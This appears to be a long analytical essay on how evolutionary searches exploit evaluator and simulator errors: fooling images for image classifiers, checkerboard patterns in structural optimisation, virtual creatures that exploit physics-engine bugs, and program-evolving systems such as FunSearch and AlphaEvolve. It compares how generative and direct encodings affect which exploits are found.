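A direct encoding does not protect against fooling images, despite the ImageNet figures. In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel affects the confidence and then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. This search works on raw pixels, and it reached 99.99 per cent confidence with images that were mostly unrecognisable. Exploits made of separate pixels therefore existed, but evolution had failed to find them.

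The mutation schedule may have been partly to blame. Each number in the direct genome initially had a 10 per cent chance of mutating, and that rate halved every 1,000 generations. With 196,608 numbers in the genome, an average of fewer than one would have changed per offspring from generation 15,000 on. Unless the program kept the rate above some minimum, the last quarter of the run cannot have achieved much.

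In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment with larger budgets and two newer networks, ResNet-50 (a 2015 design) and ViT-B/16 (2020). They first used roughly the original settings, which gave the direct encoding four times as many trials as the CPPN encoding. Then they gave both 50,000 trials per class. The table shows median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

| Network | CPPN, 2,000 trials | Direct, 8,000 trials | CPPN, 50,000 trials | Direct, 50,000 trials |
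|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 99.5% |

On AlexNet, the CPPN encoding's large lead disappears when both encodings get the longer search. On ResNet-50 the two end up close together, and on ViT-B/16 the direct encoding is ahead. Counting exploits after only the short search on AlexNet would therefore wrongly suggest that direct encodings are safer.

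Gupta and colleagues' method, SPOOF, is even simpler. It starts with a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence rises. After 50,000 trials per class, median confidence reached 96.9 per cent on AlexNet, 98.0 on ResNet-50 and 99.6 on ViT-B/16, with less than 4 per cent of the pixels changed. A search this greedy can only work if partial exploits raise the score. Under that condition, a direct encoding should need only modestly more trials than a generative one, which probably explains why the direct encoding caught up.

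These results show that the weakness persisted in classifiers newer than AlexNet, but they provide little evidence about the classifiers of 2026. Gupta and colleagues describe ViT-B/16 as arguably the current state of the art, but that network dates from 2020.

### Retesting the images on another network

Testing evolved images on a second classifier is the nearest equivalent to testing evolved designs in a second simulator. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and then scored them on another. When both networks were copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same label to 64 per cent of the images, but both had at least 99 per cent confidence in that label for only 6 per cent of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about 20 per cent.

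Most of these exploits therefore lost much of their score on retesting, but a minority depended on errors that the networks shared. Evolution could also find shared errors when fitness was the average confidence of three networks, which passed 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations. Agreement between two physics engines would similarly be weak evidence that a design does not exploit simulator errors if both engines used the same contact model.

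Nguyen and colleagues did not report this test for directly encoded images, so their results don't show whether exploits found with one encoding survive a change of evaluator more often than those found with the other.

### Repairing the classifier

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fix the evaluator. They added CPPN fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and ran evolution again.

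Retraining on fooling images did not protect the MNIST networks. Fourteen new networks were trained in sequence, each with the previous network's fooling images added to its training data, and evolution still reached a median confidence of 99.15 per cent on the last one. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. This required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has, and adding fewer did not prevent fooling.

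They suspect the difference arose because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the repaired AlexNet had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable images from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to detect the style of the encoding, so it also rejected images that people had bred to look like real things.

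A regularity bias might help if it gives all the exploits a shared style that a detector can learn, but directly encoded images, which look like static, share a style too. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network. On ResNet-50, the figure for directly encoded images fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent, while the figure for CPPN images (at the smaller budget) rose from 51.6 to 60.1. On AlexNet and ViT-B/16, both kinds of image stayed above 75 per cent. I don't expect either pattern to predict what happens after someone fixes a bug in a physics engine, because correcting an equation removes the error itself, whereas retraining only teaches a network to recognise some of the images that fooled it.

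### Some fooling images are not exploits

A high-scoring image isn't an exploit if it shows what its label describes, as a few of the CPPN images do. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 CPPN images, each with the network's label and a random label from another image. People picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

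Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement in the harder versions of the task. When people chose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10 per cent of the images, against 2 per cent by chance. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance. A few images raised the average, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. In a new experiment, they showed people ten of the images, each with the network's label and three alternatives for objects with similar colours or shapes. Agreement was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

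Most of the CPPN images were real exploits, but a careful count would have to exclude some that do resemble their labels. In another of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people also found some meaning in the static images. Asked to pick which of eight matched a label, they were right 29 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. The two kinds of image were tested with different tasks, so the results can't show which encoding's exploits are easier for people to interpret.

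### Parameterisations in gradient-based search

Researchers who optimise images using gradients call the encoding a parameterisation. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives four reasons why changing it can change the result under the same objective. A new parameterisation can make the problem easier to optimise, change how many starting points lead to each solution, exclude some images, or describe a different kind of object, such as a 3D model rendered from random angles.

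The second reason is closest to a regularity bias, and the article illustrates it with two numbers, x and y. Each number z has the error (z² − 1)², which is zero at z = 1 and z = −1. This gives four equally good solutions, two of which have matching signs. If gradient descent adjusts x and y separately in small steps, each keeps its original sign, so half of all random starts end with matching signs.

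Suppose the program instead stores x as s + a and y as s + b, where s is a shared number. From x = 0.3 and y = −0.1, separate searches end at 1 and −1. With the shared number, x has the larger effect on s, and the increase in s raises y too, so both end at 1. More starting points lead to matching solutions, but those solutions score no better than the others.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a family of networks that score how well an image matches a piece of text, as its evaluator. Optimising raw pixels produced noise-like patterns with high scores. Storing the image as a sum of layers, from 1 × 1 pixel up to the full 224 × 224, and optimising all the layers together produced recognisable volcanoes, city skylines and national flags.

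The layered version can still produce any image, including any noise pattern, because its finest layer has as many numbers as the image itself. Its whole genome is also larger than the direct one. The difference is that it reuses information, since one number in the coarsest layer shifts a colour across all 50,176 pixels. This is good evidence that a bias can steer a search away from an evaluator's errors without restricting what the search can produce.

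Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image randomly and added noise at every step, and they report that neither these disturbances nor the layers worked alone. The disturbances make the score depend less on exact pixel values, which lowers the score of a finely tuned exploit more than that of a broad shape. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same combination because unconstrained pixel searches can exploit quirks of one model, producing images that transfer poorly to others. Fort and Whitaker offer example images as evidence for the layers, but no count of how often each version ended in an exploit.

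The CPPNs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also favoured broad patterns and still produced mostly exploits, so smooth parameterisations do not reliably prevent them. The two experiments used different networks, search methods and treatment of noise, so nobody can tell which of these caused the different results.

### Checkerboards in structural optimisation

Engineers have known for decades about an exploit that involves real physics and a direct encoding, and that produces designs about as regular as they can be. It occurs in topology optimisation, where a program distributes a limited amount of material to make a bracket or beam as stiff as possible. The program divides the available space into small elements and calculates how they deform under load, a method called finite element analysis. *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization* (2026) describes the widely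 used SIMP approach, which gives each element its own density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). SIMP is therefore a direct encoding.

Without a safeguard, the optimiser often fills parts of the structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty elements. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so nobody could manufacture a load-bearing part that way. *STORX* (2026), which describes a software framework for this kind of design, attributes the pattern to the commonly used four-cornered elements, which make the checkerboard appear stiffer than it is.

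In the simulation, elements exchange forces only through shared corner points. When a large checkerboard sheet is stretched evenly, the two solid squares at each corner pull with equal force in opposite directions, so the forces balance and each solid square deforms as it would in a solid sheet. Half of the squares are solid, so the checkerboard is exactly half as stiff as a solid sheet. In correct physics, it could carry almost no load because a corner contact has no width.

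SIMP makes the checkerboard particularly attractive because it penalises intermediate densities. With a typical setting, an element's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its density, so a uniform sheet of density 0.5 has only one eighth of the stiffness of a solid one. The checkerboard uses the same amount of material as the uniform sheet but appears four times as stiff.

Even a faint checkerboard scores higher than the uniform sheet. If the densities alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, the average stiffness is (0.216 + 0.064)/2 = 0.14, which is 12 per cent above the uniform sheet's 0.125. The gain grows as the contrast increases, and a search can follow this gradient by changing each element independently. The pattern is regular because the same error applies to every element, not because the encoding reuses anything.

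A random mutation search would probably take much longer to produce a clean checkerboard than a gradient method, which adjusts every density at each step. But the example still shows that direct encodings can produce regular exploits.

#### How a filter removes the pattern

The usual remedy is to smooth the design. *STORX* uses a density filter, which replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities around it. *Diverse Topology Optimization using Modulated Neural Fields* (2025) compares its method with a standard SIMP program that also smooths the densities before the stiffness calculation.

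A filter whose weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of 1.5 elements gives the element itself a weight of 1.5, each of its four side neighbours 0.5, and each of its four diagonal neighbours about 0.09. In a full checkerboard, the side neighbours are all of the opposite kind, so after filtering a solid element has a density of 0.48 and an empty one 0.52. The stiffness of the sheet drops from 0.5 to about 0.126, almost the same as uniform grey, so the exploit no longer gives an advantage.

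After filtering, each stored density affects up to nine elements, so the encoding is generative by the definition used for genomes, although the genome is no shorter. The filter also restricts the possible designs, because no set of stored densities can produce a sharp checkerboard.

*Sequential topology optimization* (2026) uses a different filter, which averages the sensitivities (how much each element affects the score) rather than the densities, so it acts on the search and not the encoding. Bourdin notes in *Filters* that engineers first adopted this sensitivity filter as a heuristic. He later applied a filter within the equilibrium equation and proved that solutions exist and that the finite element results converge as the elements get smaller.

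Filters also exclude thin bars that would work perfectly well. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (Hagg, Gaier and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that, with a hand-designed encoding of shapes for fluid simulation, it is easy to understand which shapes the search will reach but hard to know which it will miss.

#### Smooth is not the same as repetitive

The filter works because it favours smooth designs, and a bias toward repetition would not have helped. An L-system can describe a checkerboard with a rule that alternates two symbols. A CPPN can produce one with a single sine node that receives x + y, if the weights are large enough that the output changes sign between adjacent elements. On a 10 × 10 grid with coordinates from −1 to 1, a weight of about 14 on each coordinate and a constant offset are enough.

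Mutation might take a long time to reach such large weights, so a CPPN may still avoid checkerboards in practice. But smoothness and repetition both count as regularity, and they have opposite effects on this exploit. A study that reports only that an encoding produces "regular" designs therefore omits the most important information here, the scale of the pattern relative to the scale of the error.

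### How far the comparison with a physics simulator holds

A classifier is a poor stand-in for a simulator in one important respect, because nearly every image that scores well on it in these searches is an exploit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that contains starfish. A physics engine is approximately right for most slow, ordinary movements, and many designs score well in it without exploiting its errors. If nearly all the winners are exploits under both encodings, the experiment can measure how quickly each encoding finds exploits, but it can hardly show that exploits make up a smaller share of the winners under one encoding.

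The fooling images are much better evidence about which kind of exploit each encoding finds. With the same classifier, scoring rule and search algorithm, the direct encoding produced images resembling static, and the CPPN produced regular patterns. Theory predicts this result when the evaluator's error rewards regular and irregular designs alike, and there is no obvious reason it should hold only for classifiers.

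The finite element program is closer to a robot simulator than the classifiers are, because it solves equations of mechanics and its error is numerical, with a known correction. But it makes a single calculation in which nothing moves, while in a walking simulation errors build up from one time step to the next. An exploit may then depend on timing and a chain of collisions, and a slight change to one joint can destroy it. The classifiers and the finite element program both rewarded partial exploits, which let direct encodings build exploits piece by piece. Exploits that depend on a precise sequence of contacts may be impossible to build this way.

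## Reported exploits in physics simulators, sorted by encoding

Since the 1990s, experimenters have reported exploits in simulations of moving bodies, some of which depend on particular contacts. Most of the accounts come from the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. These accounts describe how each exploit worked and often how someone repaired the simulator, but rarely how the genome built the design. The original experiments supply the encoding in some cases. Cases where it remains unknown can't count for or against either kind of encoding.

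### Sims' twitching swimmers and airborne jumpers

Sims' creatures clearly had a generative encoding. They grew from the graph genome, which Sims himself related to L-systems.

Some of Sims' creatures swam at impossible speeds. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used Euler's method to calculate motion. This worked well for typical movements, but errors accumulated in fast ones, and some creatures gained energy from the errors by quickly twitching small body parts.

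The details Sims published about his system suggest why the parts were small. A joint's maximum force is proportional to the larger cross-section of the two blocks it connects, so a small block attached to a large body gets a strong joint. Halving every dimension of the small block cuts its mass to an eighth and puts that mass half as far from the joint. Its resistance to turning falls to 1/32, so the same joint can turn it with 32 times the acceleration. Since the energy error of Euler's method grows with the square of the frequency, small, fast parts gain the most energy from it.

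The published version uses a more accurate integration method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg. Halving the time step cuts the error of a single step by a factor of about 32 with a fourth-order method like this, compared with about 4 with Euler's method. Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg also estimates its own error and adjusts the time step to match, so a creature that twitches faster is simulated in smaller steps.

Other creatures jumped far too high because an error in the collision code threw them into the air when two parts of the same body touched at their corners in a certain way. Some creatures also moved by hitting themselves with their paddles, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly.

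Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the twitching parts were copies of one another, or whether the colliding parts were a matching pair. An error that applies to every joint would have given each copy energy in the same way, but one twitching part may have been enough. These cases show that evolution can find simulator exploits with a generative encoding, but not that the exploits were regular.

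Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. His warning was about creatures built from repeated parts. But a few examples can't justify "inevitably", because a rounding error might be too small to affect which creatures survive.

### The soft robots that shrank

The soft-robot exploit depended on a shortcut in the simulator that saved computation. Lehman and colleagues describe a chain of five steps:

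1. The simulator estimated a robot's stability from its number of cells. It gave robots with many cells a short time step and robots with few cells a long one.
2. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, so their time step was long.
3. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program next checked for a collision.
4. When the physics engine found the cells below the surface, it pushed them upward to correct the error.
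5. The push gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied. The robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The energy a robot can gain from hitting the ground can grow with the square of the simulator's time step. Suppose a cell moves down at speed v and the time step is h. The cell can reach a depth of d = vh before the simulator detects the contact. If the simulator then pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, the cell can gain ½kd², the energy stored in a spring compressed by d. On real springy ground, the cell would have lost that much energy on the way in. In the simulation it lost none, because the ground exerted no force during the step. The robot therefore gains up to ½kv²h² per contact, and a step ten times as long can provide 100 times the energy.

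An upward push alone would make a robot bounce on the spot. Lehman and colleagues don't explain the sideways drift, but an uneven body would probably tip a little on each bounce and land to one side. If so, the exploit needed some asymmetry. Even so, such a small body is hard to call regular or irregular, because listing every cell already gives a short description.

The experimenters patched the system in three ways. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which removes some of the energy from each push. They raised the minimum size so robots could no longer shrink to a few cells. And they adjusted how the time step was calculated so cells sank less deeply into the ground. The first and third patches change the simulated physics, while the second excludes the bodies that benefited most from the error, along with any small robots that would have moved without it.

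Sims' improved integrator sets its time step based on measured error, whereas the soft-robot simulator based it on the number of cells, which evolution could change directly. Any such shortcut lets a design influence how accurately the simulator tests it.

#### Which encoding the robots had

Cheney and colleagues evolved their soft robots mainly with CPPNs, but also ran a direct voxel encoding for comparison. Lehman and colleagues do not say which encoding produced the vibrating robots. It was more likely the CPPN, because it can shrink a whole body at once.

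Suppose a CPPN places a voxel wherever e^(−(wd)²) is greater than 0.5, where d is the distance from the centre and w is a connection weight. On the 10 × 10 × 10 grid, with the outer cells at −1 and 1, raising the weight from 1 to 3 shrinks the body from a ball of 208 voxels to a cube of eight. To reach that size from a direct genome with about 500 filled cells, evolution would have to switch off more than 490 of them separately. If each loss lengthened the time step a little but the robot began to sink into the ground only once the robot was very small, selection would not favour most of those losses. The directly encoded robots also changed little during evolution.

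If this is right, reuse helped to produce the exploit, which can be tested. Cheney and colleagues archived their source code, settings and all their evolved robots. An experimenter could use that code, remove the three patches one at a time, evolve robots with both encodings, and count how many runs end in vibration. A third group, using a direct encoding that starts with very small bodies, would show whether the difficulty of shrinking bodies explains any difference between the encodings.

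### Off-the-shelf physics engines

Sims wrote his own physics code, so its bugs might have been specific to his program. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes Taylor and Massey's rebuild of his system in 1999 and early 2000 on MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. They kept the graph genome but replaced the blocks with round-ended cylinders, and used motors that turn each joint toward a target angle. The time step was generally 0.05 seconds, so a limb that swung back and forth five times a second got only four steps per cycle.

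Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle at the time step used. Numerical errors built up until the engine could no longer find forces that would hold the joints together. It then calculated incorrect velocities, and the creature "exploded": its body parts appeared to fly off in random directions.

The engine issued warnings when this was about to happen. Taylor and Massey's program counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the test if the total exceeded a threshold. It also stopped the test if signs such as very high speeds showed that the creature had already exploded. Like Clune's limit on joint reversals, these checks removed a class of possible exploits before selection could act on them. But a creature that gained distance from milder errors would have passed if it triggered too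 few warnings to exceed the threshold.

Taylor and Massey do not report that exploding creatures had high fitness, so the explosions show that evolution encountered simulator errors but not that it exploited them. They found a newer version of MathEngine much more stable, but they saw weaknesses in every engine they used, including Havok, another commercial product. They expected that evolution would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses. Their findings cover engines from around the year 2000 and can't establish which faults remain in today's engines.

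The biologist Thomas Ray selected for such errors on purpose. Taylor and Massey report that he used a derivative of Sims' system with the same version of MathEngine, and chose the parents himself by how attractive he found their movements. Some of his creatures came apart at certain moments and then always pulled themselves back together. He rejected any that the engine could not restore. This is good evidence that evolution with a generative encoding can maintain a useful simulator error over many generations, but little evidence of how often an automatic fitness function would produce the same result.

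Josh Bongard and Chandana Paul used the same engine and found that creatures with more left-right symmetry tended to move more efficiently. Symmetry may well help a creature crawl in correct physics, but someone would have to retest their creatures in a more accurate simulator to rule out a contribution from the engine's errors.

#### Catapults with no reported exploits

*Evolution of Virtual Catapults* (2006), by Chaumont, Egli and Adami, describes another reconstruction of Sims' system, again with the graph genome, and reports no simulator exploits. The creatures threw a block as far as possible, and 17 runs produced a great variety of throws. One creature stood on the block, somersaulted with a violent jerk and released the block at the top of the swing.

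They had given each joint only one direction of movement to keep the simulation as stable as possible. They evolved no swimmers, the group in which Sims' twitching creatures had appeared, because their engine, the Open Dynamics Engine, did not simulate fluids.

They also do not report retesting the winners in a second engine, although they designed the software so that users could easily switch engines. A retest would have been informative for the thrown blocks, which began as cubes and evolved into flat square plates that travelled farther. The plates may have had a real advantage because of their shape, or they may have benefited from how one engine handled their contact with the ground. If they lost their advantage in another engine, the second explanation would become more likely.

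### Creatures that exploited only the fitness function

Other well-known creatures moved in ways that correct physics allows. Sims first scored walkers by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, with some somersaulting to keep moving. When a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the whole trial, whether the tower is real or simulated.

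To keep creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let each one settle before its movement counted. He switched off friction and the joint forces until the centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. In his competitions, where two creatures tried to control a cube, some very tall creatures won by falling onto it, so he made taller creatures start farther away.

Peter Krčah extended Sims' work in a different simulator and selected creatures for jumping. In his first experiments, fitness was the greatest height the centre of gravity reached. Most creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krčah then based fitness on how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they were not jumping. They had a heavy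 "head" on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Krčah's *Evoluční vývoj robotických organizmů* (2013) presents an algorithm for evolving virtual creatures that is based on Sims' work, so the jumpers probably had a graph genome too. Lehman and colleagues do not state the jumpers' encoding.

Taylor and Massey found two more loopholes. Some swimmers gave one strong push and then coasted to a halt, which was enough to beat the random creatures of the early generations. Others started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. In both cases, the population often failed to find anything better. Giving more weight to speed late in the trial only partly solved the coasting problem.

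A perfect simulator would not have prevented any of these results, although many of the creatures came from the same encoding as the simulator exploits, and often from the same experiments.

### Cases with direct or unknown encodings

#### Carbon atoms at one point

In the most regular exploit in the collection, evolution put all the carbon atoms in a simulation in the same place. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon, hoping for a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. They calculated fitness with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms.

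Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula, but the Buckingham potential, a common model of forces between atoms, shows how this can happen:

V(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

Here V is the energy of two atoms at distance r, and A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. As r approaches zero, the repulsion rises only to A, while the attraction grows without limit. The model works at ordinary distances, but it assigns an infinitely low energy to two atoms at the same point.

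With 60 atoms, there are 1,770 pairs, and each pair that overlaps lowers the energy. If Punch's model had a fault like this, two overlapping atoms would already have raised the score, and a direct encoding could have added the others one at a time. An ordinary arrangement of 60 atoms takes 180 coordinates to describe, but an arrangement with every atom at the same point takes only three, so a bias toward regular designs might have helped to find it. But Lehman and colleagues do not state the encoding, so we can't tell from their account whether it did. A direct encoding can also produce a very regular exploit if the same error rewards every part, as happened with the checkerboards in structural optimisation.

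The physicists changed the model to prevent overlapping atoms. The next results also had low energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

#### An overflow and a wall

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good solution stops the aircraft without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the value overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded no strain.

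This exploit depended on one enormous value, so symmetry and repetition among parts seem to have mattered little. In a generative encoding, a shared gene might set both drums at once, but if either drum could cause the overflow, a single number in a direct encoding could be enough.

Another exploit appeared during the development of NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics engine, Torque, and let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues do not state the encoding in either case.

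#### An irregular circuit on a real chip

Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, not in a simulator, though it is often mentioned alongside these exploits. He evolved the chip's connections to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly. It worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled components that had no connection to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because they had affected it through electromagnetic coupling.

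The account in the collection suggests a direct encoding of the chip's connections, though it doesn't describe the genome. The circuit was scored on real hardware, so the physics was correct whatever the encoding. If Thompson had wanted a circuit that worked on any chip, the circuit's dependence on one chip would have been a fitness loophole.

The case does show that an odd-looking design need not be a simulator exploit. Simulators used by circuit designers generally omit the interactions this circuit used, so a simulator might have given it a lower score than it received in reality. A filter that removed every irregular design would have removed this circuit.

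Marc Schoenauer's work in geophysics is similarly ambiguous. He used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which an expert immediately rejected. The echoes may have fit several layouts, only some of them geologically plausible. In that case the error was in the scoring rule, not the simulated waves.

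### The cases side by side

| Case | Encoding | Flaw | Regular or irregular | How noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Generative (graph genome) | Simulator: integration error in fast motion | Not stated | Not stated; speeds were unrealistic |
| Airborne jumpers | Generative (graph genome) | Simulator: collision error at two corners | Not stated | Not stated; jumps were impossibly high |
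| Vibrating soft robots | Not stated; probably CPPN | Simulator: time step too long for small bodies | Too few cells to judge | Not stated |
| Overlapping carbon atoms | Not stated | Simulator: energy model allowed atoms to overlap | Extremely regular | Physicists objected to the result |
| Aircraft brake | Not stated | Simulator: numerical overflow | Not stated | Nearly perfect scores from the start |
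| Wall-walking robots | Not stated | Simulator: bug in the game engine | Not stated, apart from a wiggling motion | Robots walked up walls |
| Falling towers | Generative (graph genome) | Fitness function: rewarded falling | Simple, rigid bodies | Not stated; creatures visibly fell over |
| Somersaulting jumpers | Not stated; probably graph genome | Fitness function: measured one block's height | A head on a thin pole | High scores, then direct observation |
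| Thompson's circuit | Not stated; probably direct | No simulator; depended on one chip | Irregular | Tests of the finished circuit |

Only one of the six simulator exploits is clearly regular, and its encoding is unknown. None of the six has a confirmed direct encoding, so the table can't be used to compare the two kinds of encoding or to determine whether generative encodings produce a different type of exploit.

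As the last column shows, where the accounts explain how someone noticed the problem, the score was suspiciously good or the result looked absurd. The web page for Sims (1994), *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a set of "bloopers" with unexpected methods of cheating. None of these exploits was found by an experimenter retesting every winner.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They checked the facts, so the collection is good evidence that particular exploits happened. Sims' creatures provide at least two cases of a simulator exploit under a generative encoding, and one is enough to refute the claim that such encodings never lead to exploits.

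Nobody counted the runs that ended without an exploit, so the exploit rate is unknown. The same two published exploits could have come from ten runs, a rate of 20 per cent, or from 1,000 runs, a rate of 0.2 per cent.

Comparing the number of stories for each encoding doesn't solve this. Let N be the number of runs with an encoding, e the share that end in an exploit, and r the chance that an exploit gets noticed and reported. The expected number of reports is N × e × r, so with the subscripts g for generative and d for direct:

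reports_g / reports_d = (N_g / N_d) × (e_g / e_d) × (r_g / r_d)

Only the middle ratio shows which encoding is more prone to exploits. Suppose a collection contained three times as many stories about generative encodings as about direct ones, and exploits were equally likely to be reported under both. If researchers had run the same number of experiments with each, generative encodings would be three times as prone to exploits. If they had run three times as many with generative encodings, the two would be equally prone, and if they had run six times as many, generative encodings would be half as prone.

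For virtual creatures, N_g may well be much larger than N_d, because many researchers, including Taylor and Massey, Ray, and Chaumont and colleagues, copied Sims' encoding along with his idea. That alone could explain why the best-known exploits by virtual creatures come from a generative encoding.

Some exploits may also be more likely to be reported than others. A creature that leaps like an enormous grasshopper makes a better story than a controller with one strange weight. An experimenter may mistake an irregular robot that flails its way to a high score for a failed run, and discard it without asking why it scored well. Either tendency would favour reports of regular designs. The opposite would happen if exploits by regular designs went unnoticed because they looked like ordinary gaits.

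Lehman and colleagues observe that few such surprises are published, because researchers usually treat them as obstacles, fix the bugs and move on. A new call for anecdotes would recover some of these cases, but it would miss the runs in which nothing surprising happened. The more recent collection by Dharna and colleagues (2026) has the same limitation.

In some systems, experimenters could report a rate with little extra work. Taylor and Massey's program already counted engine warnings for every creature, and a typical run had a population of 300 for 50 to 100 generations. If experimenters published how many creatures they tested and how many each check stopped, separately for each encoding, readers could compare how often evolution reached the unstable parts of a simulator. To count exploits, experimenters would also have to record the score when each test stopped and then retest the high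 scorers.

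## Evolved programs that construct a solution

In pure mathematics, an exact calculation can often settle whether a high score is genuine, which no physics simulator can do. Several systems now use evolution to search for mathematical objects, such as dense packings and large sets of numbers, with computer programs as the genomes. A list of an object's parts is a direct encoding, but a program that prints the object is a generative one, because one number in a loop can set many parts.

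### One set written two ways

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, on 67 problems. One asks for the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to N such that, for any a and b in the set, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. A good answer is the set of all numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25. The product of any two leaves a remainder of 24, so ab + 1 is always a multiple of 25.

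For N = 10,000, this set has 400 members, and the list takes 1,954 characters, including spaces. A line of Python prints the same list in 25 characters:

`print(*range(7,10001,25))`

For N = 1,000,000, the list grows to 275,554 characters and the program to 27.

Changing the 7 in the program to 18 gives another valid set of 400 numbers, since 18 × 18 + 1 = 325 is also a multiple of 25. A direct encoding would have to replace all 400 numbers, and the mixed sets along the way would break the rule. For example, 7 × 18 + 1 = 127 is prime.

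Exceptions are easier to encode in a program than in a CPPN. To leave out 5,007, in the middle of the list, the program needs a condition that adds 23 characters, and leaving out a number near either end takes about as many. A language model can write the whole condition in one mutation, so this encoding should be a weaker barrier to irregular exploits. A program can also produce any list, because it can contain the list it prints.

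### FunSearch and its preference for symmetry

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. FunSearch mutates programs using a language model, which typically receives two high-scoring programs from the population and writes a new one. A separate evaluator runs the new program and scores what it builds.

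One problem FunSearch was applied to is finding large cap sets. In eight dimensions, a cap set is a collection of vectors with eight entries of 0, 1 or 2, no three of which are in a line. There are 6,561 such vectors to choose from. FunSearch evolves only a priority function, which gives every vector a number. A fixed piece of code then repeatedly adds the vector with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The best function produced a cap set of 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set of that size.

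No priority function can raise its score by breaking the rule, because the fixed code never adds a vector that would complete a line. This protection does not depend on regularity, since it would work just as well for a direct genome that stored 6,561 separate priorities.

Symmetry mattered more in a related problem about admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. One evolved program treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set it built unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and found a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each that a few lines of code can generate.

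Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch tended toward symmetric solutions even though these are rare. They suggest this is because symmetric solutions take less information to specify and because a language model trained on human code tends to write similar code. The selection rule is a third influence, since among programs with identical scores, FunSearch is more likely to select a shorter one as a parent. The symmetric results therefore can't be credited to the encoding alone, just as the success of CPPNs is hard to separate from that of NEAT.

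### Constructing an object or searching for one

Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in a white paper in June 2025. AlphaEvolve's programs have more room for exceptions to a regular pattern than FunSearch's, because it evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolves a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines.

An evolved program can also search for a solution instead of constructing it directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives an example from AlphaEvolve's work on tensor decompositions, which can provide faster ways to multiply matrices. The user asks for a program that can find the numbers in the decomposition, not the numbers themselves. Evolution can start from an ordinary gradient descent program and improve it.

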